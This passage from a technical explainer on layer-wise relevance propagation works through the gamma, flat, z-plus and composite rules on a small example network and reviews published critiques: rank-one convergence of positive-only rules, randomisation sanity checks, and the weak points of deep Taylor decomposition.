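A Taylor expansion at each neuron also leads to this rule, as the next section shows. In the small network, all of $h_1$'s relevance of 2 goes to $x_1$, because $x_2$ contributes negatively. The two inputs contribute equally to $h_2$, so each receives 1.5 of its relevance of 3, and the negative bias receives none. In total, $x_1$ receives 3.5 and $x_2$ receives 1.5, compared with 6 and 0 under the basic rule.

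The gamma rule is a compromise between the two. It keeps negative contributions but enlarges the positive weights by a factor $1 + \gamma$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+}\, R_j .$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the gamma rule is the basic rule. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by $\gamma$ turns each weight term into $w_{ij}/\gamma + w_{ij}^+$, whose first part vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. The limit is $a_i w_{ij}^+$ divided by the sum of these terms over $i$ plus $b_j^+$. If the activations are nonnegative, as after a ReLU, then $a_i w_{ij}^+ = z_{ij}^+$, and this limit is the z-plus rule.

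With $\gamma = 1$ in the small network, the contributions to $h_1$ count as 4 and −1, so its relevance of 2 is split into 2.67 and −0.67. The contributions to $h_2$ count as 4 and 4, with a bias of −1, so each input gets 4/7 of its relevance of 3, or 1.71. Adding the shares from both units gives the inputs relevances of 4.38 and 1.05.

For an active ReLU neuron with non-negative inputs, the denominator of the gamma rule is larger than $\gamma z_j^+$, and the negative contributions add up to less than $z_j^+$ in magnitude. A negative message therefore cannot exceed $R_j/\gamma$ in magnitude. With $\gamma = 1$, it cannot exceed the neuron's relevance, however closely the positive and negative contributions cancel.

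The flat rule ignores weights and activations and divides a neuron's relevance $R_j$ equally among its $n$ inputs, so each receives $R_j/n$. In a convolutional network, where a neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, this spreads its relevance evenly over the patch. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for lowering the resolution of a heatmap.

The following table applies the basic rule at the output and varies the rule in the hidden layer:

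| Rule in the hidden layer | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Left with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 7.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.38 | 1.05 | −0.43 |
| Gamma, γ = 10 | 3.63 | 1.44 | −0.07 |
| Gamma, γ = 100 | 3.51 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| Z-plus | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Flat | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

Setting $x_2$ to zero leaves the score at 5, and only the basic rule reflects this, by assigning $x_2$ a relevance of 0. The z-plus rule gives $x_2$ credit for raising $h_2$ but no blame for lowering $h_1$, so its 1.5 measures supporting evidence rather than net effect. Samek and colleagues defend this preference for positive contributions in convolutional layers. They argue that in a deep stack of these layers, it can be difficult to identify the positive or negative effect of each individual pixel, and that assigning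 relevance to a group of pixels together is more practical.

None of these rules has the epsilon rule's dependence on scale, because rescaling a neuron leaves its shares unchanged.

The z-plus rule's attributions depend on the sign of the output being explained. Suppose an unlikely class has a logit of −1, made up of contributions of 2 and −3. The z-plus rule assigns all of the −1 to the neuron that contributed 2, so the only neuron that raised the score counts as evidence against the class. This is one reason to use a different rule at the output layer.

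### Two treatments of the bias

Programs can also implement the same rule differently, depending on how they handle the bias. In this example, a ReLU neuron with a single input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25 has an output of 0.75, which is also its relevance. The formula in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* includes a negative bias in the negative total. With $\alpha = 1$, the positive total is therefore 1, and the input receives 0.75. A program that adds the whole bias to the positive total divides by 0.75 instead, so the input receives 1, as it would under the basic rule.

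Published maps labelled α1β0 may therefore differ even for the same network and image, and the difference grows with depth. In a chain of ten neurons that each have this ratio of bias to pre-activation, adding the whole bias multiplies the relevance by 4/3 at each neuron, or by about 18 in total, while splitting the bias by sign leaves the relevance unchanged.

### Composites

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) concluded that no single rule serves all models and datasets equally well. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, α2β1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

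Practitioners responded with composites, which assign different rules to different layers of one network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the usual pattern:

- The fully connected layers near the output get the basic rule, or the epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$.
- The convolutional layers below them get the alpha-beta rule, usually with $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 2$.
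- The input layer gets the flat rule or the z-B rule, which takes the permitted range of pixel values into account.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses LRP to find and correct image classifiers' reliance on spurious cues. It applies the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the intermediate layers, and the z-B rule near the input.

Each part of the pattern addresses a weakness of the others. In deep networks the basic rule suffers from shattered gradients, which change so erratically that they resemble noise. The alpha-beta rule gives smoother maps, but they look much the same whichever class they explain. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues apply a single rule throughout VGG-16 to explain its classification of a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps highlight almost the same areas for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog", while the composites separate the two animals.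 Extending the flat rule from the first layer to the first three, or to all convolutional layers, makes the maps progressively coarser.

Until then, the case for composites had rested on looking at such pictures. Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead measured the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the human-annotated box around the object, and divided it by the fraction of the image that the box covers. Evenly spread relevance scores 1, and higher scores mean better localisation.

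They ran the test on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007 with CaffeNet, and on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with VGG-16. Images in Pascal VOC can show several classes, so they computed a map for each class present, about 15,000 in all. These are the average scores:

| Rules | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
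| Composite with α2β1 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite with α1β0, flat rule at the input | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| α2β1 in every layer | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| α1β0 in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |

On Pascal VOC, every composite beats every single rule by a wide margin. The basic rule ranks next on Pascal VOC but last on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this difference to VGG-16's greater depth (21 layers against 13, by their count) and more shattered gradients.

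The advantage is less uniform on ImageNet. The composites with α1β0 only tie with using α2β1 in every layer. Without the correction for box size, they place 69.0% of the positive relevance inside the box, slightly less than the 70.6% for α2β1 in every layer. The best composite places 71.4% inside. Its advantage is larger for small objects. When the box covers at most a quarter of the image, it places 39.7% inside, compared with 33.2% for α2β1 in every layer.

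This test gives higher scores to maps that place positive relevance on the object, so it is informative only if the network bases its decision on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by replacing either the object or its surroundings with average pixel values. Relative to the area covered, hiding the object lowered the class score more than hiding the surroundings did, especially when the object was small. This supports using bounding boxes to evaluate maps, but a map can lie within the box and still highlight the wrong parts of the object. The test also ignores negative relevance, which is part of what distinguishes these rules.

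### The rank-one argument

If a method is meant to explain a particular class score, it is a serious defect for its maps for a cat and a dog to look alike. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, argue that this similarity follows from the mathematics of positive-only rules and gets worse with depth.

Under the z-plus rule, each layer multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix of nonnegative shares. In the small network, $h_1$ passes all its relevance to $x_1$, and $h_2$ passes half to each input. If the relevances of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are nonnegative, $x_2$ therefore receives between 0% and 50% of the total, whatever the output layer computes.

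We can insert another layer of two neurons between the hidden layer and the output. One gets three quarters of its positive input from $h_1$ and a quarter from $h_2$, and the other does the reverse. Each passes relevance to both hidden neurons, so the share of $x_2$ must now lie between 12.5% and 37.5%. A second layer of the same kind narrows the range to between 18.75% and 31.25%. Every further layer halves it, and with ten extra layers in total the range is only 0.05 percentage points wide, around 25%. The layers above can then hardly affect how the relevance is split between the inputs.

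Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Take an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and exclude limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles to each other. The product of the matrices then approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form

$$C = c\,\gamma^{\top},$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the gamma rule). Multiplying $C$ by any relevance vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^{\top} v)$, which is always a multiple of $c$. The relevance that arrives from the top of the network can therefore change the overall size or sign of the map, but not its pattern. Since heatmaps normally show relevance relative to the largest value, the size makes no visible difference.

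The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces columns inside that cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone shrinks towards a single line. This argument fails when entries are negative, because subtracting one column from another can produce a vector outside the cone.

A real network has finitely many layers, so the theorem describes a tendency toward rank one, whose speed depends on the layers. Fully connected layers mix all their inputs and approach rank one quickly. Convolutions with overlapping patches approach it more slowly. A 1×1 convolution mixes only the channels at one position, so convergence is local to that position.

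### Changing the class and randomising the weights

To find out how far ordinary networks get, Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a six-layer network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, using 200 images per network.

One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converge towards rank one, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

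*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes another test: replace a network's learned weights with random ones and compute the map again. The map should change if the method is useful for debugging, because such a method should be sensitive to what the model has learned. Experimenters can randomise one layer at a time or in a cascade from the output towards the input. Sixt and colleagues used the cascade on VGG-16 and found the same two groups of methods. In one group, the maps stayed almost the same even after the cascade reached the convolutional layers.

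According to Sixt and colleagues, the 2018 study reported a failure only for guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. They report failures for many more methods, including the z-plus rule and α2β1.

The remaining test, which checks the theorem most directly, replaces the relevance at a high layer with two different random vectors, propagates each down to the input, and measures the angle between the results. If the lower layers have rank one, the two results point along the same line, and the cosine of the angle is 1 (or −1, if the sign flips). With five random vectors per image, every method tested reached a cosine of at least 0.99 except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each activation with its value for a reference input. With the z-plus rule, the median cosine was within a millionth of 1 even on the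 six-layer network.

DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative relevance, but it lets each kind turn into the other as relevance passes backward through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that the problem comes from the lack of interaction between the signs rather than from separating them.

They suggest that users had not widely noticed the defect because most images in the standard datasets show only one kind of object. A map that highlights the object looks right for the correct class, and nobody asks for a map of another class. They also suggest that the defect may do little harm in some applications, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive by themselves and the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

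### The reply to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from a disagreement between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly in tests that randomise the weights, yet clearly outperform the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in tests that hide parts of the image. Either kind of test could be misleading, and Binder and colleagues give reasons to suspect the randomisation tests.

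Noise can also lower the SSIM score, which depends on the covariance between the two maps and is close to zero when they are unrelated. The test counts low similarity after randomizing the weights as success, so a method that drew random dots would do extremely well, although its maps would contain no information about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an unearned advantage. Binder and colleagues reject the score as a way of ranking methods because it cannot be used to separate the effect of the random weights from the noise in the method.

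They also show that a network with randomised upper layers still shares its lower layers with the original network. If those lower layers do not respond to part of an image, such as the flat surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, whether trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave that part blank in both cases. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the LRP maps still showed the contours of a fish and the facial features of a person, and still marked grass and water as irrelevant.

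Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of neurons with random, mean-zero weights, where every activation in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. The weak group's total contribution rarely exceeds a positive contribution from the strong group. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, their formula gives about a 3% probability that it does.

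In a residual network, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34 hardly changed the LRP map. The class scores also stayed strongly correlated with their original values, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

Other studies also cast doubt on these tests. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients fail the test when the maps show only the size of each attribution, but pass when the signs are kept. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on the data and the task. On its purpose-built tasks, which have several objects in each image, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that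 DeepLIFT and all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights, which agrees with the grouping that Sixt and colleagues found.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations. They also accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether random weights affect a map at all, but they object to comparing the scores of methods that pass.

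### Which rules the argument reaches

The reply weakens the randomisation results more than the rank-one argument. Noise may explain why some methods score well, but not why a map stays the same. The points about random weights and skip connections do not apply when the weights stay fixed and only the class changes. The point about unresponsive lower layers does apply, because all classes share those layers, so some similarity between their maps is expected. That alone does not explain why the z-plus maps of VGG-16 for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel are practically identical. The test with random relevance vectors does not rely on SSIM or random weights.

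*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading these maps as showing which information in the input the network used, not as scores for the inputs. On that reading, two classes may well share a map. But the map then no longer shows how much each input contributed to one particular score, which was LRP's original purpose.

The theorem applies most directly to the z-plus rule used in every layer. It does not cover α2β1, whose matrices contain negative entries, but α2β1 still converged in the experiments. Even with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, the maps converged considerably on ResNet-50, though less strongly on VGG-16.

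Composites only partly avoid this convergence. On VGG-16, the basic rule preserves the information from the fully connected layers, and convergence begins only where the alpha-beta rule is applied. Sixt and colleagues find that the upper layers can then make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker but cannot change the details within them. This is consistent with the results of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, whose composites distinguished the cat from the dog, since that requires only highlighting the right region. The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, preceded by an averaging layer that passes the same relevance pattern back to every position.

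How much class information the gamma rule loses probably depends on $\gamma$. Its matrices contain negative entries for any finite $\gamma$, so the theorem does not apply, and Sixt and colleagues' main comparison does not include the rule. But the rule approaches z-plus as $\gamma$ grows, so a large $\gamma$ in many layers should cause a similar loss. Binder and colleagues lower $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and use the basic rule in the fully connected layers, which keeps part of the network close to the basic rule. The flat rule has only non-negative shares, so it would blur the class information if it covered many layers, but composites mostly use it only at the input.

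The argument does not apply to the basic rule, which Sixt and colleagues count as a gradient method because it equals gradient times input in the ReLU networks they consider. It should not apply to the epsilon rule either, at least for small $\varepsilon$, since damping a neuron's messages does not change their signs. Shattered gradients also affect these two rules the most. The alpha-beta rule has the same trade-off between avoiding convergence and avoiding noise, because Sixt and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ large enough to prevent convergence also made the maps rather noisy.

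## Deriving the rules from Taylor expansions

The early LRP rules came from trial and error. Montavon, Bach and colleagues call the choice among them "mainly heuristic", and in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) they try to derive rules from the Taylor expansion instead. A Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, makes a separate expansion for every neuron.

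### Expanding the whole network at once

The simpler idea is to expand the network's output around a single reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

A point $\tilde{x}$ where the output is zero is called a root point, and expanding around it makes the first term vanish. If the higher-order terms are also small, the first-order terms add up to nearly $f(x)$, and each can serve as the relevance of one input. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building removed. Montavon and colleagues therefore look for the root point closest to the input.

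In the small network this works well. Near the input (2, 1) both hidden neurons are active, so $f = 2(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) = 3x_1 - 1$. The nearest root is (1/3, 1/3), where both neurons switch off. On the side of the root facing the input, the slopes are 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Multiplying them by the distances from the root to the input, 5/3 and 2/3, gives $x_1$ a relevance of 5 and $x_2$ a relevance of 0.

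In a large network, finding the nearest root is a slow optimisation problem that may have no reliable solution. Samek and colleagues add that a root even slightly outside the range of realistic data can make the network behave unpredictably, and that shattered gradients make the slopes noisy. The first-order terms can also account for none of the output. For example, when $f = x_1 x_2$ is expanded at the origin, both first-order terms are zero.

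Montavon and colleagues tried the nearest-root expansion on a network with 400 hidden neurons. Its input was two handwritten digits side by side, and its task was to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the relevances differed from the output by 24.5 on average. Part of this gap is due to their search for a root, which accepted any point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value.

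### One hidden layer, step by step

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this one difficult expansion with many easy ones. The simplest case is a network that adds up the outputs of one ReLU layer:

$$a_j = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr), \qquad f = \sum_j a_j, \qquad b_j \le 0.$$

The small network has this form once the output weight of 2 is moved into $h_1$, which then outputs 2 instead of 1.

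The derivation starts at the output, where the relevance is $\sum_j a_j$. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the only root, where this sum is zero, has every $a_j$ equal to zero. The slope of the sum with respect to each $a_j$ is 1, so each hidden neuron receives its own activation as relevance, $R_j = a_j$. In the small network these relevances are 2 and 3.

Next, each $R_j$ is expanded as a function of the inputs. An inactive neuron has nothing to share. An active one has infinitely many roots, namely all the points where its pre-activation $z_j$ is zero. To pick one, start at the input and move in some direction $v$ until the pre-activation reaches zero:

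$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - t\,v_i, \qquad t = \frac{z_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}.$$

On the active side, the slope with respect to $x_i$ is $w_{ij}$. Multiplying it by the distance $x_i - \tilde{x}_i = t\,v_i$ gives the message

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

The fractions add up to one for every direction $v$, so relevance is conserved and the bias absorbs none of it. The choice of $v$ determines how the relevance is divided among the inputs.

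The assumption $b_j \le 0$ ensures that a root exists. Every neuron is then off when all its inputs are zero, so an active neuron must switch off somewhere between the actual input and the origin. By contrast, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1)$ is active for every non-negative $x_1$ and has no root there. Ordinary trained networks do have positive biases, so when Montavon and colleagues apply their method to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, they treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance. The derivation does not cover this practical fix.

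### Rules for different kinds of input

If the inputs can be any real numbers, Montavon and colleagues choose the nearest root. The shortest path to it runs along the neuron's own weights, so $v_i = w_{ij}$, which gives the w-squared rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j .$$

The input values affect this rule only through $R_j$, and even an input that lowers the neuron gets positive relevance. For $h_1$, the nearest root is (1.5, 1.5), so raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.5 helps switch the neuron off. The rule therefore gives $x_2$ positive relevance for being below 1.5.

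Inputs from a ReLU layer cannot be negative, but the nearest root can have negative coordinates, as it does for $h_2$, where it is (1.4, −0.2). Montavon and colleagues therefore lower only the inputs with positive weights, so $v_i = x_i$ for these inputs and $v_i = 0$ for the rest. If all of them reached zero, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias would remain, so the neuron's output must reach zero somewhere along this path. Inserting this direction into the general formula gives the z-plus rule.

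Pixels have both a lower limit $l_i \le 0$ and an upper limit $u_i \ge 0$. Here the search moves pixels with positive weights towards their lower limit and pixels with negative weights towards their upper limit. The result is the z-B rule, which composites often use at the input layer:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \bigl(x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\bigr)}\, R_j .$$

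A pixel with the value 0 never receives relevance under the z-plus rule, but it can under the z-B rule if a neuron responds to darkness at that spot.

Montavon and colleagues prove that in this one-layer network all three rules conserve relevance and never produce negative relevance for their intended inputs. On the digit network, the totals from the w-squared and z-B rules matched the output, with an average error of 0.0. This match confirms the algebra but is little evidence of the maps' quality, since the shares add up to one by construction. Montavon and colleagues judged by eye that both sets of maps were blurred, but that the z-B maps were complete and well aligned with the digits, while the w-squared maps were not perfectly aligned.

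### The basic and gamma rules as expansions

The basic rule corresponds to moving straight towards the origin, $v_i = x_i$. This gives the fractions $x_i w_{ij} / \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}$, without the bias in the denominator. The version with the bias in the denominator uses the origin itself as the reference point, but the origin is a root of the neuron's linear formula only when the bias is zero.

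For the gamma rule, the search also moves towards the origin, but inputs with positive weights move $1 + \gamma$ times as fast as the others. As $\gamma$ grows, the other inputs hardly move in comparison, so the rule approaches z-plus.

In the small network, these rules differ only in where they place the root. For $h_1$, every root has the form $(r, r)$, and the neuron's relevance of 2 splits into $4 - 2r$ for $x_1$ and $2r - 2$ for $x_2$.

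| Rule | Root for $h_1$ | Root for $h_2$ | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no bias in the denominator | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 5.50 | −0.50 |
| Gamma, γ = 1, no bias in the denominator | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.5, 0.25) | 4.17 | 0.83 |
| Z-plus | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Z-B, limits 0 and 2 | (1.33, 1.33) | (0.5, 0.25) | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| W-squared | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.4, −0.2) | 1.60 | 3.40 |

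Every row adds up to 5, but none matches the 5 and 0 from expanding the whole network. Using the whole-network root, (1/3, 1/3), for both neurons would give that result.

### The epsilon rule and its missing relevance

For the epsilon rule, Samek and colleagues use a reference point at a fraction $\delta$ of the actual activations:

$$\tilde{a}_i = \delta\, a_i, \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}.$$

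Each neuron has its own $\delta$, because $\delta$ depends on the pre-activation. To check that this gives the epsilon rule, write the relevance of an active neuron as $R_j = c_j z_j$, where $c_j$ is treated as a constant. Its slope with respect to $a_i$ is then $c_j w_{ij}$, and the first-order term is

$$c_j w_{ij}\,(a_i - \delta a_i) = (1 - \delta)\,\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j = \frac{z_j}{z_j + \varepsilon} \cdot \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j .$$

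This is the epsilon rule's message. The rest of the relevance is in the value of the linear formula at the reference point. There, the pre-activation is

$$\delta\,(z_j - b_j) + b_j = \frac{\varepsilon + b_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, z_j ,$$

and multiplying it by $c_j$ gives $R_j(\varepsilon + b_j)/(z_j + \varepsilon)$, which is exactly the amount that the bias and the stabiliser absorb. Without a bias, this is positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The reference point is therefore not a true root, and the relevance that remains there never reaches the inputs. At $h_1$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, for example, $\delta$ is 1/2, the reference point is (1, 0.5), and the pre-activation there is 0.5, half its original value. Half of the neuron's relevance is lost.

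On the digit network, where the target outputs were 0 and 100, Montavon and colleagues found that the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 10$ missed the output by 32.0 on average.

Negative biases complicate this reading. If $\varepsilon = -b_j$, the reference point is a true root, as it is for $h_2$ with $\varepsilon = 1$. If $\varepsilon < -b_j$, the pre-activation at the reference point is negative, so the neuron is off there. This violates the requirement of Samek and colleagues that the reference point be on the active side, where the ReLU is linear. The basic rule with the bias in the denominator also violates it when the bias is negative. The formulas still hold in these cases, but they no longer describe an expansion of the actual ReLU neuron.

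### Relevance as activation times a constant

With one hidden layer, each neuron's relevance is exactly its activation. In a deeper network it also depends on all the layers above. Deep Taylor decomposition handles this by assuming that

$$R_j = c_j\, a_j ,$$

with a positive constant $c_j$. The neuron's relevance is then a rescaled ReLU, $c_j$ cancels out of the shares, and all the rules from the one-layer case carry over.

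Montavon and colleagues justify the assumption by looking at what the z-plus rule does in the layer above, whose neurons are numbered by $k$:

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k .$$

They argue that the factor after $a_j$ depends only weakly on the activations because it is determined mainly by the relevance in higher layers. Samek and colleagues make a similar argument for the gamma, basic and epsilon rules, where two nested sums reduce the influence of any single activation. If the assumption holds in one layer, it holds approximately in the layer below, and so on down to the input.

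This is plausible for wide layers, but it can fail badly in narrow ones. Suppose the output of the small network is $h_2 - h_1$, which is 2 at the input (2, 1). The z-plus rule assigns all of it to $h_2$, because $h_1$ contributes negatively. Written in terms of the inputs, this relevance is

$$h_2 - h_1 = (x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) - (x_1 - x_2) = 3x_2 - 1 ,$$

so it does not depend on $x_1$ at all. A Taylor expansion of it gives the full 2 to $x_2$. The constant-factor model instead treats the relevance as 2/3 of $h_2$, which rises with both inputs, and the z-plus rule then gives 1 to each. With only two neurons there is nothing to dilute the error, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that the assumption can change the result, and not just its scale.

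Sixt and Landgraf (2022) also object to this assumption in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, the most detailed critique of the theory. They point out that no single constant can be right for all inputs, since another input can give a completely different output. At best, $c_j$ is constant near one input, if the root point is close enough to that input for the network to have the same gradient at both.

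Montavon and colleagues also tried a version that does not assume a constant. They trained an additional model to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below it and the relevance above it, and expanded that model. On a digit network with two hidden layers, the total relevance differed from the output by 6.0 on average, compared with 14.7 for the whole-network expansion and 0.0 for the constant-factor model. The shares in the constant-factor model add up to one whatever $c_j$ is, so the 0.0 is not evidence for the constant. The two versions produced maps of similar quality, which is somewhat better evidence for it. But training a model for every neuron is impractical in a large network.

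### Root points and linear regions

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within one linear region the gradient is constant, so a first-order expansion is exact. If the root is in a different region from the input, the gradient there may be completely different and the error is unbounded. This problem was one motivation for expanding neurons separately, since a single ReLU neuron has only two linear regions.

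Sixt and Landgraf argue that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root is valid. The relevance being expanded depends on the layers above, so the root has to stay within the linear region of that part of the network, and none of the rules includes a check for this.

They tested it on an untrained network with a ten-dimensional input, three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights and non-positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the network's gradient at the input with its gradient at the root points. The gradients should have matched for all the root points, but with the gamma rule and $\gamma = 1$, they matched for only 38.70%. The network's output at 13.85% of the root points was exactly the same as at the original input, so moving to those points had removed nothing that the output depended on.

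The experiment aimed to show that the condition can fail, and one random network is enough for that. It does not show how often the condition fails in trained networks, though Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they can have exponentially more regions. The percentages are also in doubt because the pseudocode does not match the paper's formula for the root. The distance from the input to the root depends on the neuron's relevance in the pseudocode, but on the pre-activation in the formula. The two distances are equal only when $c_j = 1$, so some of the tested points may not have been the roots that the theory prescribes.

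The condition can also be stricter than necessary for an individual neuron. The basic rule's root for $h_1$ is the origin, where $h_2$ is off, so the network's gradient there differs from that at the input. But the relevance of $h_1$ is $2h_1$, which is linear from the origin to the input, so the expansion is exact. This argument for the basic rule is weaker in deeper networks, because a neuron's true relevance usually depends on other neurons as well.

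Sixt and Landgraf raise a similar objection to the bias assumption. With a bias of −1, the output and gradient are both zero at the origin, so the origin is not a valid root for an active neuron. The objection is correct, but it affects only rules that expand at the origin. The w-squared, z-plus and z-B rules expand at a point where the neuron is just switching off, and take the gradient from the active side.

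Smooth nonlinearities would remove the boundaries between regions, but each expansion would then add another order of derivatives, up to order $n$ in a network with $n$ layers. Sixt and Landgraf note that it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

### How much freedom the choice of root leaves

Samek and colleagues see the Taylor derivation as a strength of LRP because the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined". This argument is most convincing for the w-squared and z-B rules, which were derived from the theory. The basic and epsilon rules existed before the theory, and researchers identified their root points afterwards.

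For a single neuron with unrestricted inputs and nonzero weights, a Taylor expansion can produce any set of shares $s_i$ that add up to one, using the direction $v_i = s_i / w_{ij}$. The root (−48, −48), for example, splits $h_1$'s relevance of 2 into 100 for $x_1$ and −98 for $x_2$. Samek and colleagues list the flat rule and most settings of the alpha-beta rule as outside the framework, but this construction can also reproduce the shares these rules assign. Because the theory rules out no alternatives in this case, a Taylor explanation found after a rule was proposed gives the rule little support.

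Restricting the inputs to realistic values excludes roots like (−48, −48), but several rules still meet this restriction. When the biases are not positive, the basic, gamma and z-plus rules all have non-negative roots, so all three suit layers that follow a ReLU. Samek and colleagues also prefer roots close to the data, because distant ones bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. The z-plus rule does not follow this principle consistently. Its root for $h_1$ is (1, 1), although (1.5, 1.5) is also non-negative and closer to the input. Montavon and colleagues searched only one line segment because finding the nearest root among the permitted inputs can be difficult. This shortcut is reasonable, but it means that the rule rests partly on convenience.

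Sixt and Landgraf prove two results about this freedom. The first concerns root points that stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly. For a ReLU network, the whole recursion then reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. With a root at the origin and no relevance there, this is gradient times input. Fixed roots therefore offer no escape from noisy gradients, which was one of the reasons for expanding layer by layer.

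The second result concerns root points that move with the input. The expansion one layer below then depends on how fast the root moves, which the theory does not restrict. In the small network, the relevance of $h_1$ is $2(h_1 - \tilde{h}_1)$, where $\tilde{h}_1$ is the root. At the current value $h_1 = 1$, a root fixed at 0 gives a relevance of 2, which rises by 2 for each unit increase in $h_1$. A root of $10(h_1 - 1)$ is also 0 at this value and gives the same relevance, but the relevance falls by 18 for each unit increase. In the next step, the z-plus rule would give all of this relevance to $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify practically any explanation.

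The constant-factor assumption would exclude this example, because it requires relevance to rise in proportion to activation. The result therefore shows that the Taylor expansion alone does not determine LRP's rules, but it does not show that those rules can produce any map. The choice of rules depends largely on the assumption about $c_j$, which is only an approximation.

One possible repair is to learn the root points from data instead of choosing them by hand, as Kindermans and colleagues proposed in 2018 with PatternAttribution. But Sixt and colleagues found that PatternAttribution's explanations were also independent of the parameters of later layers. Sixt and Landgraf see no solution to the theory's problems and recommend other approaches, such as measuring which information can be deleted without changing the output.

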